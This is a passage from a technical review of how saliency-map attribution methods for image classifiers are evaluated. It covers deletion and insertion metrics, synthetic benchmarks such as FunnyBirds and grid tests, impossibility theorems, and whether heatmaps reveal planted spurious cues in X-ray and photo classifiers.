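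Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. Measuring it requires deciding what the explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs bear on that claim, and how to combine the results, and the explanation's purpose has to justify these choices. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send with the reasons for refusing a loan. For a medical image, the right metric is sufficiency or insertion if the user wants to know whether a lesion alone would have led to the diagnosis, and comprehensiveness or deletion if the user wants to know whether the diagnosis would have been the same without it.

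This seems right, but it doesn't justify every disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between criteria is different from mismeasuring a fixed one. The conflict between fixed-colour rankings, which ROAD largely removed, came mostly from measurement error. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful, and readers can rarely tell from a published score whether the disagreement comes from different criteria or from measurement error.

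### Optimizing the score itself

If a large insertion area defines a good heatmap, one can train a network to produce heatmaps with large areas. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, do this with a method called Ra-NEM. A second network reads the classifier's internal layers and gives every pixel a value. The classifier itself stays fixed. Each training step works as follows:

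1. Draw a random number k.
2. Keep the k highest-ranked pixels and replace the rest with zeros, a blurred copy or noise.
3. Adjust the second network so that the classifier gives the original class a higher probability.

The insertion area is the average probability over all values of k, so the probability at a random k is an unbiased estimate of it. Choosing the top k pixels has no useful derivative, so Ra-NEM uses a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Training took 12 to 16 minutes per classifier. After that, generating a heatmap took 0.004 seconds on average, compared with nearly 13 seconds for RISE.

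Møller and colleagues scored the methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | ViT (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.532 | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.502 | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.254 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.313 | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.456 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.395 | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.506 |

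Ra-NEM came first on three networks and fifth of nine on VGG-16. Møller and colleagues suggest that on VGG-16 it sometimes predicts the wrong region because it doesn't optimize anything for the individual picture.

A high score for Ra-NEM shows that its top-ranked pixels keep the class probability high under the fillings it trained with. It is not independent evidence that the heatmap is faithful in any wider sense, because the test and the training objective are nearly the same. Møller and colleagues state that they assume these areas are worth maximizing. They also report that Ra-NEM's maps are stable under small changes to the picture and change when the weights are randomized. On ResNet-50, removing 16.8% of the picture in Ra-NEM's order changed the predicted class, compared with 24.2% for RISE. These results add some support for the maps, although the last one comes from another deletion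 test that fills with zeros.

Optimizing a heatmap for insertion can also fail to optimize it for deletion. For example, if a model computes max(x₁, x₂) and ignores a third input, x₃, the orders (x₁, x₂, x₃) and (x₁, x₃, x₂) have identical insertion curves because x₁ alone gives the full output. In deletion, however, the output reaches zero after two removals with the first order and three with the second. Training on insertion therefore doesn't favor the first order, even though only that order ranks the irrelevant input last.

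The second network could also learn to fool the classifier, as Fong and Vedaldi's masks did before they added a smoothness constraint. Ra-NEM has no such constraint. It has to work on pictures it hasn't seen and with three different fillings, which should make picture-specific tricks harder to learn, but it could still learn patterns that fool the classifier on many pictures.

### Do these tests favour perturbation methods?

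RISE and the deletion test both remove parts of a picture and average the resulting class probabilities. RISE should therefore do well in the test, whether or not we can learn much from darkened pictures about how the network handles normal ones.

Infidelity, the third criterion that Shanklin and colleagues consider, makes the overlap easy to see. Yeh and colleagues proposed it in 2019. It compares the change in score that an attribution φ predicts for a random change I with the change that actually occurs:

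```
infidelity = average over I of  ( Σ_i φ_i · I_i  −  [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )²
```

For the three-input function above, single-feature ablation gives the attribution (0, 0, 0.4) and Shapley values give (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Here are their infidelities for two kinds of change, where lower is better:

| Change | Ablation | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one input at random | 0 | 0.06 |
| Remove all three inputs | 0.36 | 0 |

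Ablation scores perfectly in the first row because the test repeats the measurement used to compute its attributions. Shapley values score perfectly in the second row because they satisfy completeness. The distribution of changes therefore largely determines which method scores best.

In real comparisons, the advantage of perturbation methods is less consistent. In Møller and colleagues' table, RISE had the highest score on VGG-16, but on ConvNeXt and the transformer it scored below integrated gradients, which uses no masks. Masking pixels, as the test does, evidently doesn't guarantee a method a higher score. Møller and colleagues suggest that RISE's smooth maps suit older convolutional networks better than networks that process a picture in patches.

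Gevaert and colleagues' results also suggest that the coarseness of a map affects how it scores. On the larger pictures, Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP tended to do well on the same metrics, while DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and expected gradients did well on others. Kernel SHAP perturbs the picture and Grad-CAM doesn't, but both produce coarse maps, whereas the other three are gradient-like methods with fine-grained maps. So a metric that seems to favour perturbation may instead favour large, solid regions.

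The choice of filling can still change which of two closely matched methods ranks higher. On ConvNeXt, integrated gradients beat RISE 0.332 to 0.253 when the deletion test used zeros and the insertion test used blur. When both tests used the same filling, RISE won with all three fillings that Møller and colleagues tried (0.267 to 0.191 with zeros, for example). They describe the ranking as stable, which is true of Ra-NEM's first place but not of the order below it.

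Gradient methods can also benefit from sharing an assumption with the test. Gradient times input estimates the effect of setting a pixel to zero, and Brocki and Chung's test sets pixels to zero, which may explain some of the large gain for signed methods. A comparison is more convincing if it replaces deleted pixels with values that none of the competing methods used as a baseline. ROAD's neighbour averages would work for most of the methods here, but not for one that uses a blurred copy of the picture as its baseline.

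## Images and networks built so that the right answer is known

Deletion tests are hard to interpret because nobody knows which pixels an ordinary network relied on. Researchers can get round this by building images or networks for which at least part of the answer is known in advance.

In the grid test, they join four pictures of different classes into a 2-by-2 grid and run the network on the whole grid. A heatmap for the class in the top-left cell should stay within that cell. The score is the cell's share of the positive attribution:

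```
L = positive attribution in the cell / positive attribution in the whole grid
```

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one 0.25. Rao and colleagues built their grids from pictures the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, so each cell contained strong evidence for its own class and probably little for the others. *How to Probe* (2025) still applies the test to ImageNet pictures.

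The grid test can wrongly penalize a heatmap, because the network may use the other cells. The convolutional layers process the whole grid, and pooling combines the evidence from every position into one score per class. One of Rao and colleagues' grids had two breeds of dog in opposite corners, and occlusion gave both dogs positive importance for one breed's class. A faithful heatmap would mark both dogs, and the grid test would penalize it for marking the other breed.

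### Cutting off the other cells

Rao and colleagues therefore changed the network so that each cell passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the layers that compute the class scores. In this fully disconnected test, pixels in the other three cells have no path to the top-left cell's score, so any attribution to them is wrong. Deleting the other cells would not guarantee that they have no influence, because the shape and position of the holes could still affect the score.

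They also put pictures of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells. A method that highlights anything typical of the class, whether or not the score depends on it, will mark both. Grad-CAM does this, as an example with one channel shows. The channel responds to both dogs, but only the top-left dog can affect the score:

```
                        top left   top right   bottom left   bottom right
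activation                 4           0            0              4
gradient                   1           0            0              0
Grad-CAM                   1           0            0              1
gradient × activation      4           0            0              0
```

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, which gives 1/4, and applies that weight at every position, so half of its attribution goes to a dog that cannot affect the score. Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM also give each channel a single weight and had the same problem, while LayerCAM, which weights each position separately, did not.

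The partly disconnected test keeps the separate scoring layers but runs the convolutional layers across the whole grid, so pixels near a border can influence a neighbouring cell, as in an ordinary network. The results were very similar to those of the fully disconnected test.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Because Grad-CAM usually explains only the top of the network, Rao and colleagues made the comparison fairer by running every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. They first used VGG11 and ResNet-18. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, extended the comparison to seven networks and added LRP. The main results were:

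| Method | Grid test at the input | Grid test at the last convolutional layer | Fully disconnected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Close to chance | About as good as Grad-CAM | Nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Very poor | Good | Marks both pictures of the repeated class |
| LRP, positive contributions only in the convolutional layers | Good | Good | Nearly perfect |
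| Occlusion | Good on about half the grids | Much better | Good |
| RISE | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

Grad-CAM performs much better than integrated gradients when each method is applied at its usual layer. They perform almost equally well when both are applied at the last convolutional layer, so much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage came from an easier task. On the ResNets, the methods had to agree because all three reduce to CAM at that layer. Their agreement on the VGG networks is better evidence, since those networks have more layers left to explain.

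The nearly perfect scores in the last column are also less impressive than they look. Gradient methods pass automatically because the gradient is zero wherever there is no connection. The test doesn't measure whether a method marked the right pixels inside the correct cell, and Rao and colleagues treat it as a coarse check that a faithful method must pass.

RISE may have done badly for reasons specific to this comparison. Rao and colleagues used 1,000 masks, while RISE's developers used 4,000 to 8,000. RISE also gives irrelevant pixels positive values, and the grid score counts every positive value, so RISE can score badly even when it ranks the pixels correctly.

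LRP's good results depended on its settings. One version has a parameter, γ, that gives extra weight to positive contributions. The maps at the input were poor when γ was 0.01 or below, but larger values worked well. Rao and colleagues explain that ignoring negative contributions preserves the signs of the last layer's attributions, so the input map keeps that layer's good localization. This may also be why a rule that Sixt and colleagues found nearly insensitive to the class can do well here, since the upper layers use a different rule and have already selected the cell.

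*Playing the network backward* (2026) found that the coarseness of the maps had a similar effect. Its pointing game counts a hit if any of the highest-scoring pixels lies on the object. LIME and Kernel SHAP give every pixel in a segment the same value, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie for the highest score. Testing just one of the tied pixels, chosen at random, removed most of the two methods' advantage. Averaging every map over 16-by-16-pixel blocks brought the leading methods' scores closer together, although different methods led on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a transformer.

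### Smoothing, and why batch normalization matters

Integrated gradients and gradient times input give noisy maps when computed at the input. Rao and colleagues blurred the finished maps with a Gaussian kernel, which needs no further passes through the network. On VGG11 and VGG19, blurred integrated gradients at the input scored higher on the grid test than Grad-CAM at the last layer.

Blurring helps because nearby positive and negative values cancel. Suppose the pixels in the correct cell have attributions of 5, −3, 4 and −2, and those in a neighbouring cell have 3, −5, 2 and −4. The correct cell has 9 of the 14 units of positive attribution, a score of 0.64. Adding up the pixels in each cell first gives totals of 4 and −4, which raises the score to 1 using only information already in the original map.

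Blurring removes detail from the maps. The best kernel was 257 pixels wide, wider than a 224-pixel cell. The blurred maps also tended to do well on the same grids as Grad-CAM's. On VGG11, the rank correlation between the two methods' scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80.

On ResNet-18, blurring improved integrated gradients but not gradient times input. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalization, which rescales each channel's values and centres them around zero. Centring makes the sign of a value partly arbitrary, so the sign of gradient times input becomes partly arbitrary too. The information about whether a feature helps or hurts moves into the biases. They tested this by adding batch normalization to VGG11, and larger blurring kernels no longer gave any systematic improvement. This is good evidence because the rest of the design stayed the same. Integrated gradients may avoid this problem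 because its scores must add up to the actual change in output, which includes the effect of the biases.

### Birds with removable parts

A grid shows only which cell mattered. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built *FunnyBirds* to measure how much each part of an object mattered. They rendered 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To remove a part, they rendered the bird again without it, which leaves no grey hole in the picture. They also removed random parts from half of the training pictures, so a bird without a beak is not new to the network.

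The reference importance of a part is the drop in the class score when the part is missing. For a heatmap, the part's importance is the sum of the attribution inside its outline. Here is a made-up example:

| | Wings | Tail | Beak | Eyes | Feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in class score | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Attribution inside the part | 30 | 20 | 25 | 2 | 5 |

The heatmap swaps the ranks of the tail and the beak, and those of the eyes and the feet, so the rank correlation is 0.8. Hesse and colleagues rescale the correlation to run from 0 to 1, which gives a correctness score of 0.9. Unrelated rankings score 0.5.

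They average correctness with two other scores. Completeness measures whether the marked parts are enough for the prediction and necessary for it, with a penalty for marking irrelevant parts. Contrastivity uses two other species that each share two parts with the bird, and checks whether the heatmap for each species favours the parts it shares. These are the correctness scores, with the overall averages in brackets:

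| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 (0.85) | 0.59 (0.81) | 0.65 (0.82) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 (0.86) | 0.55 (0.69) | 0.70 (0.66) |
| RISE | 0.73 (0.78) | 0.56 (0.62) | 0.79 (0.77) |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 (0.69) | 0.54 (0.64) | 0.51 (0.57) |

Integrated gradients had the best average over the three networks, but Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on VGG-16 and well behind on ResNet-50. On ResNet-50, all four methods were only a little better than chance at ranking the parts. LIME scored about as well as integrated gradients on completeness. Its overall average was only about 0.3, but that figure means little because Hesse and colleagues treated its maps as binary and entered zero for the other two scores.

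BagNet had the highest overall average, 0.90. This network classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, so its heatmap comes almost directly from that calculation.

The "right answer" here is still a convention. It is found by removing one part at a time, which, like other single ablations, undervalues parts that can replace each other. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a simplified model that processes each part separately. A method that divides credit between interchangeable parts could score lower without being wrong.

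### Networks trained to accept a missing patch

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) applied the same idea to ImageNet photographs, which have no removable parts. They divided each picture into 16 patches and trained the network further, with one random patch blanked out in half of the pictures. They then blanked each patch in turn, recorded the drop in the class score, and calculated the rank correlation between these drops and the attribution in each patch. As with F-Fidelity, the patches blanked during training are random, and the same network is used for every attribution method.

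The further training raised ResNet-50's accuracy only slightly on complete pictures, from 76.1% to 76.9%. The gain was larger, from 41.9% to 54.0%, when each picture was missing the patch whose removal did the most damage.

They compared this test with three others on ResNet-50. Higher is better in every column, but the columns have different scales:

| Method | Deletion curve | One patch, ordinary network | One patch, retrained network | FunnyBirds correctness |
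|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 | 0.555 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 | 0.576 |
| Integrated gradients, noise baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.562 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 | 0.587 |
| Gradient times input | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.545 |

Grad-CAM led on the ordinary network but fell behind integrated gradients with a noise baseline on the network trained on images with missing patches. Part of Grad-CAM's lead may have come from how the ordinary network responded to missing patches. Overall, the methods ranked similarly in the two one-patch tests, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

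The noise baseline also beat the zero baseline, even though the test fills patches with zeros, so a method doesn't always benefit from using the same fill as the test. SmoothGrad lowered the score of every method Hesse and colleagues combined it with. Taking absolute values lowered the score of integrated gradients with a noise baseline from 0.255 to 0.125, which is further evidence that the signs carry information.

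Even the best of these correlations is low. BagNet reached 0.797, so a good attribution can score well on this test when the network's structure allows one. The low scores suggest either that a single number per patch is a poor summary of ResNet-50 or that existing methods produce the wrong numbers, but this experiment can't show which.

### Other architectures and adversarial training

The design of the network affected the scores as much as the choice of method. In the 2024 benchmark, most methods scored highest on VGG-16, lower on ResNet-50 and lowest on a transformer. Scores fell as ResNets became deeper or wider. Removing batch normalization raised scores, and then removing biases raised them further for almost all methods. Grad-CAM and its variant XGrad-CAM tended to score highest on the networks that were easier to explain, while integrated gradients with a noise baseline tended to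 score highest on the harder ones.

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, tested nine methods on 12 ImageNet networks. Ten of these were ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five architectures. Adversarial training shows a network pictures with tiny changes designed to fool it, so that it learns to resist them. The other two were ResNet-50s trained on a mixture of normal and altered pictures.

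Adversarial training significantly improved the localization of gradient methods but made no significant difference to CAM-based or perturbation methods. This makes sense because a network that resists tiny changes has smoother gradients. The improvement comes from the network rather than the attribution method, and the same training reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 56.3%. Training on the mixture kept accuracy at about 77% and gave localization scores between those of the ordinary and adversarially trained versions.

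Adversarially trained networks are less confident, which lowers both the deletion and insertion curves whatever the heatmap looks like. This may be why the two scores seemed to show much broader effects, with these networks doing better on deletion and worse on insertion for every family of methods. Across networks, average confidence correlated at 0.88 with the deletion area. Nourelahi and colleagues therefore advise against using these scores to compare networks that differ in confidence.

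The next table gives the average localization accuracy over ten networks, excluding the two trained on the mixture. A map counts as correct if the box around its bright region overlaps the object's box enough.

| Method | Correct (%) | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 62.3 | 0.03 s |
| Extremal perturbation (Fong and colleagues, 2019) | 59.1 | 32 s |
| RISE | 56.7 | 8.5 s |
| Gradient | 47.0 | 0.03 s |
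| LIME | 45.5 | 7.2 s |
| Integrated gradients | 45.0 | 0.2 s |
| SHAP | 42.6 | 1.1 s |
| Meaningful perturbation (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) | 31.6 | 7.5 s |

Grad-CAM and RISE were among the top three methods on all four metrics, and Nourelahi and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for an arbitrary convolutional network. That recommendation holds on average, but Grad-CAM's localization varied far more between networks than any other method's, with a standard deviation of 14 points. The table also compares how well methods find objects, each at its usual layer. Coarse maps from the last layer have an advantage in this comparison, as they did in Rao and colleagues' grids.

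### Benchmarks since 2025

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) uses images with known answers to test the evaluation metrics. The researchers placed circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so a background could not reveal the class. The networks reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers took the shape's pixels as the correct map and measured how closely ten attribution methods matched it on four networks. They then checked which metrics agreed with this result, and repeated the check on FunnyBirds.

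Average drop, one of the metrics in Cai's comparison of CAM methods, agreed least on both datasets. ROAD and a new score that combines it with coherency and complexity both did well. In a separate test on ImageNet, a useless map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels got average drop and ADCC scores comparable to those of real methods, but a low ROAD score.

The correct maps in this dataset are less certain than they look. High accuracy shows that the networks use the shape, but a network could recognize a triangle from one corner alone. The background could also affect the score for a particular picture even if backgrounds carry no information on average, as with the random corner in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

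Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from those that a trained model uses. They take the features the model uses as the ground truth and measure them by removing components, as FunnyBirds does. They extend this approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and find significant limitations in nine widely used methods. *FunnyNodules* (2025) provides a customizable medical dataset for measuring correctness and contrastivity, and demonstrates it on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* tests path methods on the original FunnyBirds dataset with the same three network designs.

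*XAI-Units* (2025) pairs synthetic data with networks whose weights the researchers set by hand. Controlling the data alone doesn't determine which features a trained network uses, because several models can fit the same data equally well while using different features. Setting the weights makes the right answer more certain, but a handcrafted network resembles VGG-16 even less than a network trained on cartoon birds does.

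All of these tests give up some realism so that the right answer is certain. A hospital that wants to check heatmaps from its X-ray network has no images of the same lungs with individual parts removed, and rewiring or retraining the network would change what it is trying to explain. Rankings can also differ between synthetic and real images. For integrated gradients on ResNet-50, the zero baseline beat the noise baseline on FunnyBirds but lost to it on ImageNet. Hesse and colleagues therefore recommend running both kinds of benchmark.

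A failure in a controlled test can be more informative than a success if its cause is clear. Grad-CAM marked the disconnected dog because of its averaging, which can cause the same error in the X-ray network. A high score on FunnyBirds is not as strong a reason to expect a good heatmap for that network.

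## Finding a misleading cue: a theorem and practical tests

Hospitals and developers often use heatmaps to check whether a network relies on something it shouldn't, such as the background of a photograph or a hospital's marker on an X-ray. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions one such case, an Inception network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner.

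Checking for a misleading cue requires knowing how the score would respond if the cue changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of the most popular attribution methods can't reliably predict such responses.

### Two functions with the same attribution

Suppose a model has one feature, t, with a current value of 1 and a baseline of 0. The model could be either of these functions:

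```
f(t) = t

g(t) = 2t         for t up to 0.75
       3 − 2t     for t from 0.75 to 1
```

Both f and g return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Since t is the only feature, any method that satisfies completeness must attribute the whole difference to it, so t gets an attribution of 1 for both functions. But lowering t from 1 to 0.9 lowers f to 0.9 and raises g to 1.2, so someone who sees only the attribution can't tell whether lowering t will lower or raise the output.

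Conversely, a feature can have an attribution of zero even when the output depends on it. The function max(t, 1 − t) responds exactly as f does near t = 1, but its attribution is 0 because it returns 1 at both t = 1 and the baseline.

### The impossibility theorem

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. "Linear" means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. Linearity extends the example to pictures, because t still gets an attribution of 1 when f or g is added to functions of the other pixels.

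The first condition is that the baseline must lie outside the range of changes in question, as a black image does for any pixel that isn't nearly black. The second is that the class of possible models must include models that behave in either of the two suspected ways near the input and continue piecewise linearly further away. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

Now take any two ways in which the output might respond to a feature near the input, and any rule for choosing between them from the attribution. The rule's guaranteed success rates satisfy

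```
success rate if the first is true + success rate if the second is true ≤ 1
```

In the example, a rule that answers "rising" with probability p when it sees an attribution of 1 is right about f with probability p and right about g with probability 1 − p. These two probabilities sum to 1, as they do for a coin flip.

This worst-case result doesn't show that trained networks behave like g. Bilodeau and colleagues add an average-case result for the simple models axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random. For some baselines, the attribution's sign differs from the slope's more than a quarter of the time.

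The theorem covers integrated gradients, from the gradient family, and SHAP, from the perturbation family, but no family as a whole. Grad-CAM and its relatives fall outside it because they don't divide the score among the pixels. Plain gradients, RISE and occlusion fall outside it too. Methods the theorem doesn't cover can still fail, though. Occlusion can't distinguish f from g either, because replacing t with 0 lowers both outputs by 1.

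The plain gradient does separate them, with slopes of 1 and −2, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects sensitivity to small enough changes. For larger changes, it can be wrong. Lowering t to 0.5 leaves g at 1, whereas a slope of −2 predicts 2. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves more generally that if the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one input gives no information about its values elsewhere, because one can smoothly join the known piece to any other function.

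Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, then tested whether attributions predicted the direction and size of the network's response. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. The image result is weak evidence about hospital markers, because each feature was a single pixel. A marker covers many pixels, and a small change to one pixel probably has almost no effect.

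### Each method fits its own neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight attribution methods all approximate the network with a linear function. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use to fit this function, and in whether they match the network's outputs or its gradients.

| Method | Altered inputs | What the fit matches |
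|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Copies with vanishingly little noise | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Copies with noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Copies with noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Copies faded very slightly towards zero | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Copies faded by any amount | Gradients |
| Occlusion | One feature singled out at a time | Outputs |
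| LIME and Kernel SHAP | Random sets of features removed, with different weights | Outputs |

For g, the gradient gives −2, the slope at the input, while integrated gradients gives 1, the average slope along the whole path. Each value is the best fit to g within the neighbourhood its method uses.

Han and colleagues call their main result a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any linear function can achieve. So there is no point in looking for the best method before choosing a neighbourhood. A neighbourhood used to check whether a network relies on a marker should contain the same X-ray with and without the marker. The faded copies of the image that integrated gradients uses seem a poor choice for this.

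Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT don't fit the framework, so it can't tell us which neighbourhood their heatmaps describe.

### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then querying the model. Suppose we want to know whether changing ten pixels of a watermark by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. We can run the network on random changes within that range and answer yes if the output changes. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, roughly 20,000 runs detect a real effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a single pixel, their formula gives a 92% detection rate after five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this search is impractical for a whole watermark.

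A hospital can usually run an easier test by pasting the marker onto X-rays that lack it and checking whether the prediction changes. Adebayo and colleagues measure reliance this way in the 2022 paper. Among pictures that the network doesn't already assign to the marker's class, they calculate the share that switch to that class when the marker is added. The test needs one extra forward pass per picture and no heatmap.

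But someone has to suspect the marker before they can paste it. A heatmap would be most valuable if it pointed to a cue nobody had thought of.

### Planted cues

To test whether heatmaps can reveal a misleading cue, researchers plant one in the training data. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, using images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then classified empty skies and forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

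Heatmaps from 15 methods were compared with a reference that marked the whole background and none of the animal. For 13 methods, the structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70, compared with practically zero for random maps. The other two, Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, scored below 0.1. With a second reference, which weighted the background by the method's own map of the empty scene, every method scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad scored highest. This result is less convincing because it partly compares each method with itself.

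Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw each network's predictions and heatmaps and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. With gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients maps, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network, and 2, 2 and 3 for a network that relied on backgrounds. Most participants said that the maps for the second network didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected networks with other faults more firmly, mainly because the predicted labels were wrong. Users can't detect reliance on backgrounds from the labels when the network's predictions are correct.

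In their 2022 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues separated cues the user knows about from cues the user doesn't. In one task, a network estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. They added a hospital tag to every training picture from one class, children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, the cue was a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as reliant on the cue only if adding it moved more than 85% of other pictures into that class, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

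These are the average SSIM scores for the hand X-rays. The first three columns compare a heatmap with one that marks only the cue. The last column compares the reliant network's heatmaps with the sound network's on pictures without the tag, which might be the only pictures an unsuspecting user looks at.

| Method | Tag, reliant network (high is good) | Blur, reliant network (high) | Tag, sound network (low) | Similarity of the two networks without the tag (low) |
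|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps marked the tag but not the blur. They also marked the tag when the network ignored it, sometimes with only slightly lower scores, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the network relies on it. Guided backpropagation had the best score for the tag but also the most false alarms, which is consistent with its tendency to reproduce the image.

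Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last column that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown tag. This seems right for guided backpropagation. For the other methods, similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 are weak on Adebayo and colleagues' own scale, so the two networks' maps did look different. But noisy maps from two sound networks might differ just as much, and the table doesn't include that comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanation methods may work for unknown cues. Even then, a difference between two networks' maps only helps someone who has a sound network to compare with.

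A second user study, with 200 people, tested whether knowing about possible cues helps. Participants again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. These are the median ratings for a network that relied on a planted cue, where a low rating is correct:

| Shown with the predictions | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
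| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the network, even when they knew what kind of problem to look for. Only TCAV's concept scores led informed participants to reject it. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user names, such as "hospital tag", so it is closer to a direct query than to a heatmap.

### Heatmaps that led to a cue

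Heatmaps have sometimes pointed to a cue that researchers could then confirm. For the network that distinguished doctors from nurses, Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, and balancing the training pictures raised the accuracy. That change in accuracy is much better evidence of a misleading cue than the heatmaps alone.

In the best-known example, from 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed a photographer's watermark in an LRP map for a picture of a horse, then found that the watermark was specific to that class. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older technique, not a deep network. The deep network they compared it with focused on the horse and rider. *Feature salience* (2026) disputes the lesson many people drew from this, that LRP can systematically reveal what a model has learned. It argues that attributions depend on how much a feature stands out, not on how informative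 it is about the class. The false alarms with the hospital tag fit this objection. Pasting the watermark onto pictures of cars is a more direct test of whether the classifier relies on it.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a clearer success with a patch planted in CIFAR-10. As the patch became more common in the training data, ResNets and a transformer misclassified more ships with the patch as dogs, and a growing share of the top 10% of pixels in the maps fell inside it. The maps therefore reflected the strength of the shortcut, but the researchers knew in advance where to look.

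Other recent methods look for patterns across a whole data set, because a single odd heatmap is easy to miss or overinterpret. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution, and uses permutation tests to compare the rankings from different networks. This should work best for a cue that stays in one place, such as a marker in the corner of an X-ray. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) handles cues that move by averaging each heatmap within meaningful image segments.

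*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups attribution maps by recurring spatial patterns, then masks the suspicious regions to see whether the trained network's performance changes. Masking can show that a suggested cue was a false alarm.

### Agreement with radiologists

Without a particular cue in mind, people tend to judge a heatmap by whether it marks what an expert would mark. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared seven methods with radiologists on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding as the reference. Three others independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each.

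Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 was generally the best method. But averaged over the ten findings, its overlap with the reference was 24% lower than the radiologists', and its brightest point fell inside the outline 29% less often. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76%. Results were worst for small findings and complicated shapes, as one would expect from a 14-by-14 grid. On two of the ten findings, though, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference more than the radiologists did.

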